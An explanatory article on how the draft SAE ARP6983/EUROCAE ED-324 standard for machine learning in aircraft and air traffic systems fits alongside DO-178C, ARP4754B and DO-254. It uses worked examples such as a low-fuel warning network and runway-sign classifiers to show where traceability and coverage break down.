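# How the SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 machine learning standard fits with DO-178C, ARP4754 and existing aviation assurance

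## How aircraft systems and software are assured without machine learning

SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 is a draft aviation standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. SAE International, a standards body based in the United States, and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, are writing it jointly as one document with two numbers. They plan to leave the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and electronics in force. This raises the questions of which work the older standards still govern when a system contains a trained model, where the new standard takes over, and whether the combined evidence is enough for an aviation authority to approve the system.

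In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for WG-114, the working group responsible for ED-324, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Any description of its content therefore applies to a particular draft.

The older standards rely on development assurance, which is planned, documented work meant to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. Nobody can test a complex system in every state it might reach, so part of the confidence in it has to come from how engineers developed it. A low-fuel warning is simple enough to follow from requirements through to implementation.

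### From hazard to assurance level

The warning exists because large aeroplanes have had incidents and accidents in which fuel ran low or engines flamed out from lack of fuel. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave that reason in *NPA 2011-13* (2011), which proposed new rules for fuel indication. The alerts then in service had no standard trigger point, and FlightGlobal quoted the agency as saying that some were not independent of the normal fuel gauge. EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, CS-25, now require a cockpit alert for any tank that should not run empty. The alert must come on when the usable fuel left in the tank would run the engines for 30 minutes at cruise, and no single failure may affect both the alert and that tank's gauge.

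Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which works out the effects of each function failing. The low-fuel warning can fail by staying silent when fuel is low or by sounding when fuel is plentiful. A silent warning matters less while the gauge works, since the crew can still read the quantity. If the gauge also reads too high, neither shows the crew that fuel is low. EASA's proposal listed erroneous high readings and loss of the gauge among the failures that applicants should analyse.

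The severity of the worst outcome sets the assurance level. A failure that could be catastrophic, which usually means the loss of the aircraft, gives level A. Hazardous failures give level B, major ones C and minor ones D, while level E is for functions with no effect on safety. If the assessment for this aircraft rates a warning that stays silent as major, because the independent gauge remains available, the warning is a level C function. On another design, the same function might be assigned a higher level.

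The level determines how much assurance work the developers must do. It is not a failure rate, and nobody calculates how often level C software will fail.

### From aircraft function to item

The next document is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), which EUROCAE publishes as ED-79B. It covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, down to the point where software writing or circuit design begins.

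At this stage, engineers turn "warn the crew about low fuel" into system requirements. One might set the fuel quantity in each tank that triggers the alert, and another how quickly the alert must follow. Engineers then validate the requirements by checking that they are the right ones. For example, they check whether the stated quantity gives 30 minutes at cruise with these engines, and whether that still holds when the aircraft banks and the fuel moves to one side of the tank. Verification shows that the finished system meets the requirements, but a system that meets them can still be unsafe if nobody validated the quantity they specify.

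The engineers also allocate each requirement to an item, a piece of software or hardware with a defined boundary. For the warning, the items might be a fuel probe, the electronics that read it, and a program that compares the reading with a threshold. Each item receives its own item development assurance level (IDAL). ARP4754B leaves the development of the items to DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, and refers the reader to ARP4761A for safety assessment methods.

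Much of the literature on machine learning in aviation cites the previous revision, ARP4754A. The difference matters little here, because both revisions leave software and hardware development to other documents. ARP4754A predates DO-178C and refers to the earlier DO-178B, while ARP4754B refers to DO-178C. ARP4754B's companion for safety assessment is the newer ARP4761A. SAE International's *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) supplements ARP4754B on points that users may find unclear.

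### From requirements to code

DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C, applies from the level of the software item. It is organized around objectives, which are results that the developers must show they have achieved. The developers choose the activities they use to achieve them.

They normally write two layers of requirements. High-level requirements represent "what" and low-level requirements represent "how" (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*). For the warning, a high-level requirement might be that the software sets the alert when a valid fuel reading stays below the threshold for ten seconds. The low-level requirements would give the sampling rate, the filter that smooths out sloshing fuel, the counter that measures the ten seconds and the output the program sets. A programmer should be able to write the code directly from these low-level requirements.

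Some low-level requirements, such as the limits on the fixed-point arithmetic in the filter, come from design decisions rather than from the system requirements. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. Developers report them to the people responsible for system safety, in case a sensible programming choice has created a hazard.

The threshold may vary with the tank and the engine, so developers may prefer to keep it in a separate file. This file is a parameter data item (PDI), meaning data that changes what the software does without changing its executable code. It has the same assurance level as the software that reads it. The developers either verify the file together with the code or test the code over the whole range of values the file could hold.

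For traceability, developers record links from each system requirement to high-level requirements, then to low-level requirements and the lines of code that implement them. They also link each requirement to the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links down to find a requirement that nobody implemented, or up from any line of code to find the system requirement it serves. Pothon reports that European authorities dislike it when developers merge high-level and low-level requirements, because the larger jump can hide gaps that a trace would otherwise expose.

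The developers derive their tests from the requirements, including tests of abnormal inputs such as those from a broken probe. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Because the tests come from the requirements, a line that never ran may be one that the requirements don't explain. The tests may have missed part of a requirement, a requirement may be missing, or the line may serve no purpose, in which case the developers should normally remove it.

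Coverage has three grades. To illustrate the difference, suppose one line of the warning program sets the alert if the reading is valid and the quantity is below the threshold.

- Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. A single test, with a valid reading and low fuel, is enough here.
- Decision coverage requires the whole condition to come out both true and false. A second test, with a valid reading and plenty of fuel, supplies the false case.
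- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires evidence that each part of the condition can change the result on its own. That takes a third test, with low fuel and an invalid reading. Without it, a programmer could have left out the validity check and nobody would know.

### What changes between levels A and D

The table shows what DO-178C requires at each level. "With independence" means that someone other than the author must check the work.

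| Level | Worst failure | Objectives (with independence) | Low-level requirements and trace to code | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 (30) | Required | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 (18) | Required | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 (5) | Required | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 (2) | Not required | None |

The work is broadly similar from Level A to Level C. Level A adds MC/DC and much more independent checking. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, may also insert instructions that can't be traced to the source. At Level A, developers must verify these separately.

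The large reduction in requirements is from level C to level D. Level D software still needs high-level requirements that trace to the system requirements, and tests that cover them. Developers do not have to submit low-level requirements or source code as evidence, so the recorded trace can stop at the high-level requirements. Under the previous revision, DO-178B, developers had to produce both at level D, although almost none of the checks on them applied. According to Pothon, the main benefit of dropping them was that developers could more easily use bought-in software whose vendor does not supply the source code.

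A companion document to DO-178C explains that developers of level D software may still need source code after this change, because they must be able to regenerate the program from their archive. The source code is no longer part of the case they present to the authority. The authority relies mostly on tests of the software from the outside, which it accepts because a failure would do little harm.

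### The same chain for hardware

If the designers put the threshold comparison into a programmable chip, DO-254, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-80, applies in place of DO-178C. It covers equipment from complete replaceable units down to circuit boards and custom-programmed chips. The process follows a similar sequence to DO-178C. Engineers capture the requirements for the hardware item, work through a conceptual and then a detailed design, build it, and verify the result against the requirements. They maintain traceability between the stages and apply more rigour at the higher levels.

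DO-254 dates from 2000, well before anyone was designing avionics around neural networks. A joint committee began revising it in 2024, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* gives 2028 as the expected date for the new edition. Until at least then, a machine learning standard will have to work with the current edition.

### Why the standards have force without being law

Industry committees wrote all of these documents, and none of them is law. An aviation authority's regulations state what an aircraft must achieve. Apart from the rules for engines, US regulations do not directly address the airworthiness of software. A standard gains official standing when an authority recognises it as a means of compliance, a method it accepts for showing that a product meets the regulations.

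EASA recognises DO-178C in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its guidance on assuring airborne software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a matching circular. EASA describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance and states that its use is not mandatory. A company can use another method if that method meets the requirements, gives an equivalent level of software safety and is approved by EASA for the product in question. In practice that is a lot to prove from scratch. A company that chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the software's level, but it knows in advance what the authority will want to see.

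EASA also recognizes three supplements that adapt DO-178C to formal methods, object-oriented programming and model-based development. Each supplement changes or adds objectives for one technique and leaves the core text alone. None of them covers machine learning. The new standard starts at a higher level, between the system and its software, where it defines its own unit, the machine learning constituent. It is therefore not a fourth supplement to DO-178C.

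### The committee and its documents

The new standard comes from a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. It was formed in 2019, and its members come from industry, the aviation authorities and universities. People from Airbus and Thales chair the European side. The committee's subgroups cover subjects including the machine learning life cycle, implementation and verification, and system safety.

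The committee's first publication was SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, usually known by its subtitle, the Statement of Concerns. The committee compared existing standards with the way people develop machine learning and concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. SAE dates the document to 30 April 2021, while EUROCAE lists its own edition, ER-022, under 31 December 2020. A taxonomy of terms, AIR6987/ER-027, followed in December 2024.

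The standard has taken longer than the committee hoped. An earlier version of the working group's EUROCAE page gave the end of 2025 as the target. In August 2025 the committee presented its seventh draft at an FAA meeting, and the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a new date of June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report then gave the third quarter of 2026, and by late October the date was 31 December. Comments probably explain much of the delay. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the public consultation that EUROCAE opened that August drew many more.

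The committee wants authorities to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, as they have recognised DO-178C, but publication alone will not give it that status. EASA referred to the draft in its first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. Some of the practical help will also arrive late, as EUROCAE lists June 2027 for both the supporting information and the worked use cases.

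## Why a trained model breaks the trace from requirement to code

The committee's case for a new standard begins with its Statement of Concerns, which SAE International presents as a gap analysis of existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE summarized the gap in their 2025 slides. In conventional engineering, people write down what they know as requirements, design software that other people can read, and trace the source code to what the function must do. In machine learning, engineering starts from data, and it produces a design that people cannot directly understand and whose details do not trace directly to the function's needs.

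As a result, structural coverage loses its value and unintended behaviour becomes harder to find through testing. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) raised the same concerns a year earlier. It came from an aerospace research institute at Texas A&M University and had contributors from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The argument is strong for a network that interprets camera images, but much weaker for a small network with a few numerical inputs.

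### How a neuron stores its behaviour

Suppose the fuel probe in the low-fuel warning sits near the back of the tank. When the nose rises, fuel flows toward it and the probe reads too high. The designers correct the reading with a neural network, which consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, then adds the results to another stored number called the bias. It then usually passes the total through a fixed function. Training automatically adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs are close to the right answers for a set of examples. The developers then freeze the weights and biases, so the network does not learn in flight.

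A single neuron without the final function could run on this code:

```
total = bias
for i = 1 to 2:
    total = total + weight[i] * input[i]
fuel = total
```

The first input is the depth of fuel at the probe in centimetres, and the second is the aircraft's pitch in degrees, with nose up as positive. If training gives weights of 20 and −15 and a bias of 10, the estimate at a depth of 24 cm is 490 kg in level flight and 415 kg with the nose five degrees up. With a warning threshold of 500 kg, the crew gets the alert in both cases.

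If the second weight changes from −15 to +15, the estimate in level flight is still 490 kg, but with the nose five degrees up it becomes 565 kg. The warning then does not trigger, even though the tank holds only 415 kg. The code has not changed, and each line still traces to the same requirement to compute a weighted sum. One test in level flight runs every line, and it passes with either weight because the pitch input is zero.

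*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a basic difference from classical software, because data rather than instructions essentially determines how a machine learning component behaves. The difficulty is knowing beforehand that the output will be right, not randomness in operation. A frozen network gives the "same input, same output every time", as Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace told a conference panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025).

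### Requirements made of examples

To meet ARP4754B, engineers can validate the warning threshold by calculating how long the fuel will last. For a network that recognises objects, the training examples contain part of the specification. AVSI asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian or a car would be, and nobody has a complete answer. AVSI concluded that a training set was not an adequate substitute for a specification, because the set may be incomplete and may not represent the inputs the system will receive.

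Reviewing the examples is also less reliable than reviewing text. Changes to an image that no person would notice can make a network give the wrong answer, so a reviewer may approve an image without seeing the features the network responds to.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, wrote detailed data requirements for networks that detect and classify airport signs. They required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged the images with these conditions, which let a reviewer trace a requirement to the matching images and back.

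The conditions combine in 1,296 ways, while the published traceability matrix covers 552 images, 48 of them with snow. The tags can show that every condition is present, but not that 48 snowy images are enough, or that the network will give the right answer for a combination that was not in its training data.

Engineers can still state some of a network's requirements in words and validate them in the usual way. These include what the function must achieve, how accurate it must be, and its operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of inputs and conditions in which it has to work. In the fuel example, engineers can also calculate the right quantity for any depth and pitch from the shape of the tank, but no such formula exists for a photograph of a runway sign.

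### Code that traces and numbers that do not

The program that runs a large network is mostly the loop above, repeated over bigger tables. It has ordinary requirements, such as which multiplications to carry out, with what precision and within how many milliseconds. Programmers can trace each line of code to a requirement, but not the numbers in the tables.

With a single neuron, an engineer could explain the second weight as the kilograms to subtract for each degree of pitch, but this kind of explanation stops working once neurons feed other neurons. A weight in the middle of the network multiplies a quantity that has no name or unit, and its effect on the output depends on the weights that come after it. Training again from different starting values usually produces different weights with similar performance, so an individual weight has no single correct value. AVSI pointed out that developers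 can extract the weights and connections, but that these do not describe the intended behaviour.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) observed that tracing a parameter to a requirement would first require tracing the training data, because the data determined the parameter. The sign project showed that this is possible for the dataset as a whole, but a reviewer still can't tell from that trace why one weight is −15.

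Weights resemble the parameter data items that DO-178C already covers, such as the separate file for the warning threshold, but a reviewer has no independent figure to compare a weight with. A conventional fuel correction could use a parameter data item containing a table with a row for each depth and a column for each pitch angle. The entry for 24 cm and five degrees would be 415 kg. The engineers would have calculated it from the tank drawings or measured it on a tilted tank, and a reviewer could repeat the work. A wrong entry would affect only estimates near that depth and angle, whereas a wrong weight can affect the output across the whole input range.

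In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) ruled out parameter data items because developers would have to verify all the program behaviour that results from the parameter file. That is practical for a small, simple set of parameters, but they considered it impossible for a large network that nobody can interpret.

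The size of the input range also matters. If the probe reads from 0 to 100 cm in millimetre steps and the pitch runs from −20 to +20 degrees in tenth-of-a-degree steps, the fuel neuron has about 400,000 possible input pairs, and a computer could check them all against the tank's geometry. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggested covering the inputs at high resolution for some low-complexity systems, so that their weights would not need to be explained.

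### Full coverage from one test

The level-flight test of the fuel neuron runs every line, so it gives full statement coverage. It also gives full decision coverage, because the loop condition is true while inputs remain and false when they run out. The condition has only one part, so MC/DC requires no further tests.

Larger networks are no harder to cover. Many use a function that replaces negative totals with zero, which a programmer might write as an if-statement. Covering both branches would then require one neuron with a positive total and another with a negative total, and a single input to a network of any size will normally produce both. Bezzecchi and colleagues also say that one test is enough for 100% coverage.

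A developer could therefore report the same coverage figure after one test or ten thousand. In the fuel example, a second test with the nose up would have exposed the wrong weight, but the coverage report would not have shown that this test was missing. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded in a 2021 analysis that developers can meet the coverage objectives for a network, but that the result is not representative and other work has to take its place.

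Coverage remains useful for the code around the network. For example, if no test has entered a branch that handles a broken probe, coverage will show the gap.

### Finding behaviour that nobody intended

In ordinary code, an unintended function usually needs extra lines, which traceability or coverage can expose, but a network can acquire one without any extra code. In the fuel example, a change of sign in a table made the warning go silent in a climb. AVSI noted that developers may be unable to trace such an implementation back to its requirements, in which case existing methods cannot show that it has no unintended functions.

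Other methods can find some of them. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a range. AVSI described a verification algorithm, Reluplex, that worked on a collision avoidance network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. By comparison, a network that reads handwritten digits, a standard beginner's exercise, may have about 630,000 nodes. By 2020, newer tools were much faster, but AVSI noted that nobody had yet shown them working on real systems.

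Cofer reported a later case in which engineers used a tool called Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. They discovered this fault without having to interpret the network's weights. However, they had to think of the property before they could check it, whereas an unexplained line in a coverage report can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of.

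### Level D without a new standard

The best objection to the gap argument is that a missing trace matters only where DO-178C requires one. Developers of Level D software don't have to present low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage, so a neural network may be able to meet the existing rules at that level.

Dmitriev and colleagues tested this in 2021 by going through DO-178C objective by objective. In their proposed workflow, engineers write text requirements and train the network at system level, then give the trained network to the software team as a design to implement in code. The text serves as the high-level requirements and the network as the low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues borrowed this arrangement from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement for model-based development.

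The trace now breaks between the high-level and low-level requirements, where level D has no objectives. Only three objectives apply at level D in the three DO-178C tables that cover checking the design, the code and the verification results.

- Developers must confirm the partitioning that keeps software of different levels apart. The study assumed that all the software was level D, so this did not apply.
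- They must show that any parameter data item is correct and complete. The study did not treat the weights as one.
- They must show that tests cover the high-level requirements. As these are in text, ordinary methods are enough.

They concluded that a level D network could satisfy every applicable objective in DO-178C, DO-254 and ARP4754A, provided it was trained on labelled examples and did not learn in operation.

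This is a convincing reading of the standards because level D involves so little examination of the inside of any program. Cofer made the same point, describing level D software as a black box with no objectives related to unintended function, but still suggested that a level D network might need further evidence, including its ODD, its training and verification data and its basic architecture.

### The Recommended Cruise Level network

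Collins Aerospace took a level D neural network to the FAA. The network is used in the Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the suggestion. The network is compact and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the company began with a white paper describing the network's design and ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions on a particular project. The agreement applies to this network under several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for equipment. Although the network was only one component of a larger program, the FAA did not reduce the assurance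 it required for that reason.

Ford told the panel that the work with the FAA had taken more than a year. Evans reported that the function was not a new capability and that Collins had chosen it to test the certification path.

The case shows that the FAA can accept a learned function within its existing process, but not that DO-178C alone was enough, since Collins also gave the FAA information about training data that no conventional level D program would need. The case was also favourable because a conventional algorithm for the same task already existed and could supply an expected answer to compare with the network's. Developers of a vision system do not have such an algorithm. The issue paper settles only how Collins may show compliance for this function. It is not a general rule for other applicants or an approval of the equipment.

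### Two networks for level C

AIA, the trade association for American aerospace companies, argues that machine learning should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. The existing requirements allow equal treatment at level D. At level C, it would require a network to have traceable low-level requirements and meaningful statement coverage.

In their 2023 runway sign project, Dmitriev and colleagues tried a different way to reach level C. Their earlier level D version only informed the pilot. The new version could support a cockpit alert or automatic braking if the aircraft was about to pass a holding position sign without the controller's approval.

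They ran two networks in parallel and used a safety monitor to compare the results. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same sign and place it in roughly the same part of the image. It measures the match by dividing the area the two predicted boxes share by the total area they cover. The team set the minimum ratio at 0.32 to keep the system's output available more than 95% of the time. They argued that each network then needed only level D assurance, while the system as a whole reached level C.

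They assessed 23 objectives that level C adds to level D. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the trained networks instead of the final program, and justified five through the design with two networks. Their detailed table relies on the two networks for only four of those five. For the other, an analysis of how software components affect each other, it points to traditional methods that were outside the study. The four objectives are:

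- identifying derived low-level requirements
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- achieving statement coverage.

The gap argument implies problems in these same places. The second network substitutes for the trace and for meaningful coverage rather than restoring them, and it works only if the two networks make different mistakes.

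To make the two networks less likely to share mistakes, the team used different architectures, programming languages and developers, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. But both datasets followed the same written requirements, which listed dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk but not night. If an aircraft with this system taxied at night, both networks could miss the same sign, and the monitor would have no disagreement to detect. All the images were simulated, so the study demonstrates an argument but is not evidence of performance at a real airport.

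An authority might also reject the lower level for each network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a reduced level for a machine learning element just because it is part of a larger system.

As a different substitute, Durand and colleagues proposed treating the network as a black box and estimating how often it fails across its ODD. In their example, failing to detect a runway is a major failure with a limit of one in 10,000 approaches. By ordinary statistics, showing with 95% confidence that the network meets that limit would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. For a catastrophic failure with a limit of one in a billion, it would take about three billion. They therefore proposed sampling methods that need fewer simulated cases, but the result still depends on how well the simulation and the stated conditions match real flights.

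Research at level A has moved further from the objectives of DO-178C. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), written with GE researchers, uses the Overarching Properties, which require an applicant to argue for three general claims: that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra has no unacceptable effect on safety. AVSI considered the same approach in 2020 and thought it suited machine learning, but warned that the claims would be no easier to justify.

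## The machine learning constituent and its place between system and software

The draft standard adds a unit that the older standards lack, the machine learning constituent (MLC). SAE International and EUROCAE define it as one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. It has a defined boundary and is "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". Engineers can build it in hardware, software or both. This definition comes from Draft 7 and may have changed since.

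The network that corrects the fuel reading shows how a constituent differs from a model, an item and a system:

- The model is the network itself, meaning its structure, weights and biases.
- The constituent also includes the code that scales the depth and pitch readings for the network and converts its output into kilograms.
- The item could be the whole program, which also compares the quantity with the threshold and counts the ten seconds.
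- The system includes the probe, its electronics, the program and the cockpit alert.

The data processing belongs inside the boundary because a mistake there can make a correctly trained model give wrong outputs. If the aircraft's code scaled pitch to half the value used in training, the neuron would make only half the necessary correction, even with the weights the engineers had tested.

### Containing items or sitting inside one

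Earlier drafts defined the constituent more narrowly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) quotes a version that defines it as a set of hardware or software items that implement machine learning. The glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, gives a similar definition and places the constituent between the system and the item. Under that wording, a constituent could not be smaller than an item. Draft 7 instead bases the definition on the models and their processing, which allows two arrangements.

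A category 1 constituent contains several items. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that would fit this category, although the paper does not use the committee's term. An ordinary processor works with an accelerator, a circuit specialised in multiplying matrices, on a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture. The processor sends a start signal with the memory address of the instructions. The accelerator then copies the data from shared memory, multiplies it, writes back the result and signals that it has finished. In an aircraft, the processor's program would be a software item under DO-178C and the accelerator a hardware item under DO-254, and the network would need both to produce its output.

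In category 2, the constituent is part of one item. An example is the helicopter weight estimator in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026). Helicopters have no onboard weight sensor, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, which gives a very conservative estimate. Engineers from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA trained a network to estimate the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals.

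The constituent checks that these inputs are within the ODD, scales them, runs the network and converts the result into a weight. Other code in the same software item, outside the constituent, handles the computer's inputs and outputs and records data for in-service monitoring. DO-178C applies to the whole item, while the draft standard applies only to the constituent.

The arrangement also affects where engineers can check the finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot verify at the level of individual items that the implemented model still behaves like the trained one. They would have to test the processor and the chip together for the accelerator, but can test the complete program for the weight estimator.

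### A layer between the existing standards

The machine learning constituent places the draft standard between the system standards and the item standards. The committee plans to use the same layer for ground-based air traffic systems.

| Level | Aircraft | Air traffic systems |
|---|---|---|
| System | ARP4754B, with ARP4761A for safety assessment | Regulation (EU) 2017/373 in Europe |
| ML constituent | ARP6983/ED-324 | ARP6983/ED-324 |
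| Software item | DO-178C | DO-278A/ED-109A or ED-153 |
| Electronic hardware item | DO-254 | DO-254 |

Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this layer with DO-297, the guidance for integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share a computer. DO-297 covers the problems that sharing creates, such as dividing memory and processor time so that one function cannot disturb another. Developers still write the programs under DO-178C and design the electronics under DO-254. The comparison describes the new layer's position well, but DO-297 helps engineers combine parts designed from requirements, whereas the draft standard covers creating a design from data.

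Most work above and below the layer stays the same. System engineers still define the function, validate its requirements, allocate them and verify the finished system. The safety assessment process is largely unchanged, with some added interpretation for machine learning. Items without a trained model follow DO-178C or DO-254 as before. The committee treats the sensors, graphics processors and memory that support a constituent as ordinary hardware, which can fail at random.

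### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. EASA and the committee join two of these into a W. The first V produces a trained and verified model on development computers. The second V turns that model into avionics software or hardware and verifies it again.

Learning assurance is the confidence gained while developing the machine learning constituent. EASA defines it much like development assurance, except that the errors to find and correct are those of a data-driven learning process. The constituent must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs that were not in its training data, and be robust to noise and abnormal inputs.

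**Requirements and architecture.** Engineers start with the system requirements allocated to the constituent and add the operational design domain and the required performance, stability and robustness. Learning assurance also requires them to describe the domain in terms of the data the model will receive. Belcaid and colleagues did this for a ground-based system that detects intruding drones with a camera. At system level, they specified drones between half a metre and one metre in size, in sunny or slightly cloudy weather, between 6 am and 10 pm. For the constituent, they translated these conditions into image properties, such as brightness and the drone's size in pixels and position in the picture.

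**Data management.** Engineers collect and prepare the data and divide it into training, validation and test sets. Learning assurance treats a flaw in the data as a development error that engineers must find and correct. Belcaid and colleagues compared their images with the constituent's ODD and found 70% of the drones in a narrow central area, although the ODD required an even spread. A network trained on these images could have learned to associate drones with the centre and missed those entering from the side. The team surrounded each picture with background images and cropped a window at random, so that the drones appeared all over the frame. This and other changes more than tripled the dataset. Cropping corrects the positions but adds no new drones or flights, so the number of images overstates the variety of the evidence.

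During model design and training, engineers choose the network's architecture, then train and optimise the network. The result is the ML model description (MLMD), which records the architecture and the parameter values. Learning assurance adds a documented history from the raw data through the training runs to this version of the model, so that engineers can investigate a fault later.

**Validation.** In aviation, validation means checking that the requirements are correct and complete, whereas in machine learning, a validation set is the data that developers use to compare and tune models. To validate the weight estimator's requirements in the aviation sense, engineers would have to determine whether an average error of 3% is acceptable for the terrain warning system that might use the weight, which they cannot do by testing the network. Learning assurance extends this kind of validation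 to the ODD and the data requirements.

During verification, engineers check the datasets, the data processing and the trained model against their requirements. Learning assurance adds evidence about inputs that nobody tested. Valot and colleagues required an average error below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight and measured 1.9% on data that they had not used in training. They also required a 99% probability that the average error across the whole operational design domain (ODD) would lie within 5% of the measured value. They calculated that this required more than 1,811 test samples, and they had 2,110. The calculation allows for chance in the choice of samples, but it would not reveal that the samples came from the wrong kind of flights.

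The second V covers the model's implementation and integration, which follow the item standards. Learning assurance adds a check that the model keeps its performance when it moves from the training computer to the avionics.

In practice, engineers repeat these steps. For example, if they find a weakness in the model, they may narrow the ODD and then check the data again.

### The link to safety assessment

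The functional hazard assessment still comes first, and its result determines whether a project can use the draft standard. Issue 1 is limited to level C and below, or to AL 3 and SWAL 2 on the two scales for ground systems. The objectives vary with the level, as they do in DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

Issue 1 covers only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples with known answers and freeze it before use. It leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately. Issue 2 is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. EUROCAE lists a gap analysis on that subject for June 2027.

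ED-324's restriction to supervised learning can also affect safety features. Valot and colleagues planned a second model to recognise unusual combinations of flight parameters. ED-324 does not cover the model's unsupervised training, which uses examples without known answers. They kept this model outside the constituent, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to agree with the authority on another means of compliance.

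The constituent needs the full rigour of the level that the safety assessment assigns to it. EASA does not allow less rigour just because the constituent is part of a larger system. This rule concerns only size and position, so it does not exclude the argument that Dmitriev and colleagues made from independence for their two sign-reading networks.

### Correct software that gives wrong answers

The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These descriptions seem hard to reconcile. Ordinary avionics software has no accepted error rate, although developers may leave a known defect in place at approval if they record it as an open problem.

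*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains why a frozen network can have a failure probability. Safety engineers normally set numerical targets only for hardware, which can fail at random. A frozen network does not fail at random, but its inputs vary from flight to flight. Its failure probability is therefore the probability of meeting an input that it gets wrong.

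A requirement that sets a threshold on this probability connects the two descriptions. "The network shall miss the sign in no more than 10% of images" is either met or not met for a given network and ODD. If it is met, the software is correct in the committee's sense, even though some of its answers are wrong.

Pai shows where such a figure could come from, using an aircraft braking system adapted from later work by Dmitriev and colleagues. The system's constituent detects No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor and limits it to one in 1,000 flight hours. Once this limit is divided among the components, the constituent may miss a sign in at most one of 5,000 taxi operations.

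The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the constituent confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, this happens about once in 20,000 times, well within the limit. The highest acceptable miss rate per image is about 12.4%, so the demanding safety target places a fairly modest requirement on the network.

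The result depends heavily on misses being independent, and misses in consecutive images of the same sign are not. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them, a 10% miss rate per image means missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent and uses the independence assumption only to set requirements, not to verify them. Developers would have to verify the constituent with realistic image sequences. The limit for whole taxi operations is therefore the more important test, and it is much harder to meet than one would expect from the 10% figure. By ordinary statistics, showing with 95% confidence that the constituent meets this limit would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss.

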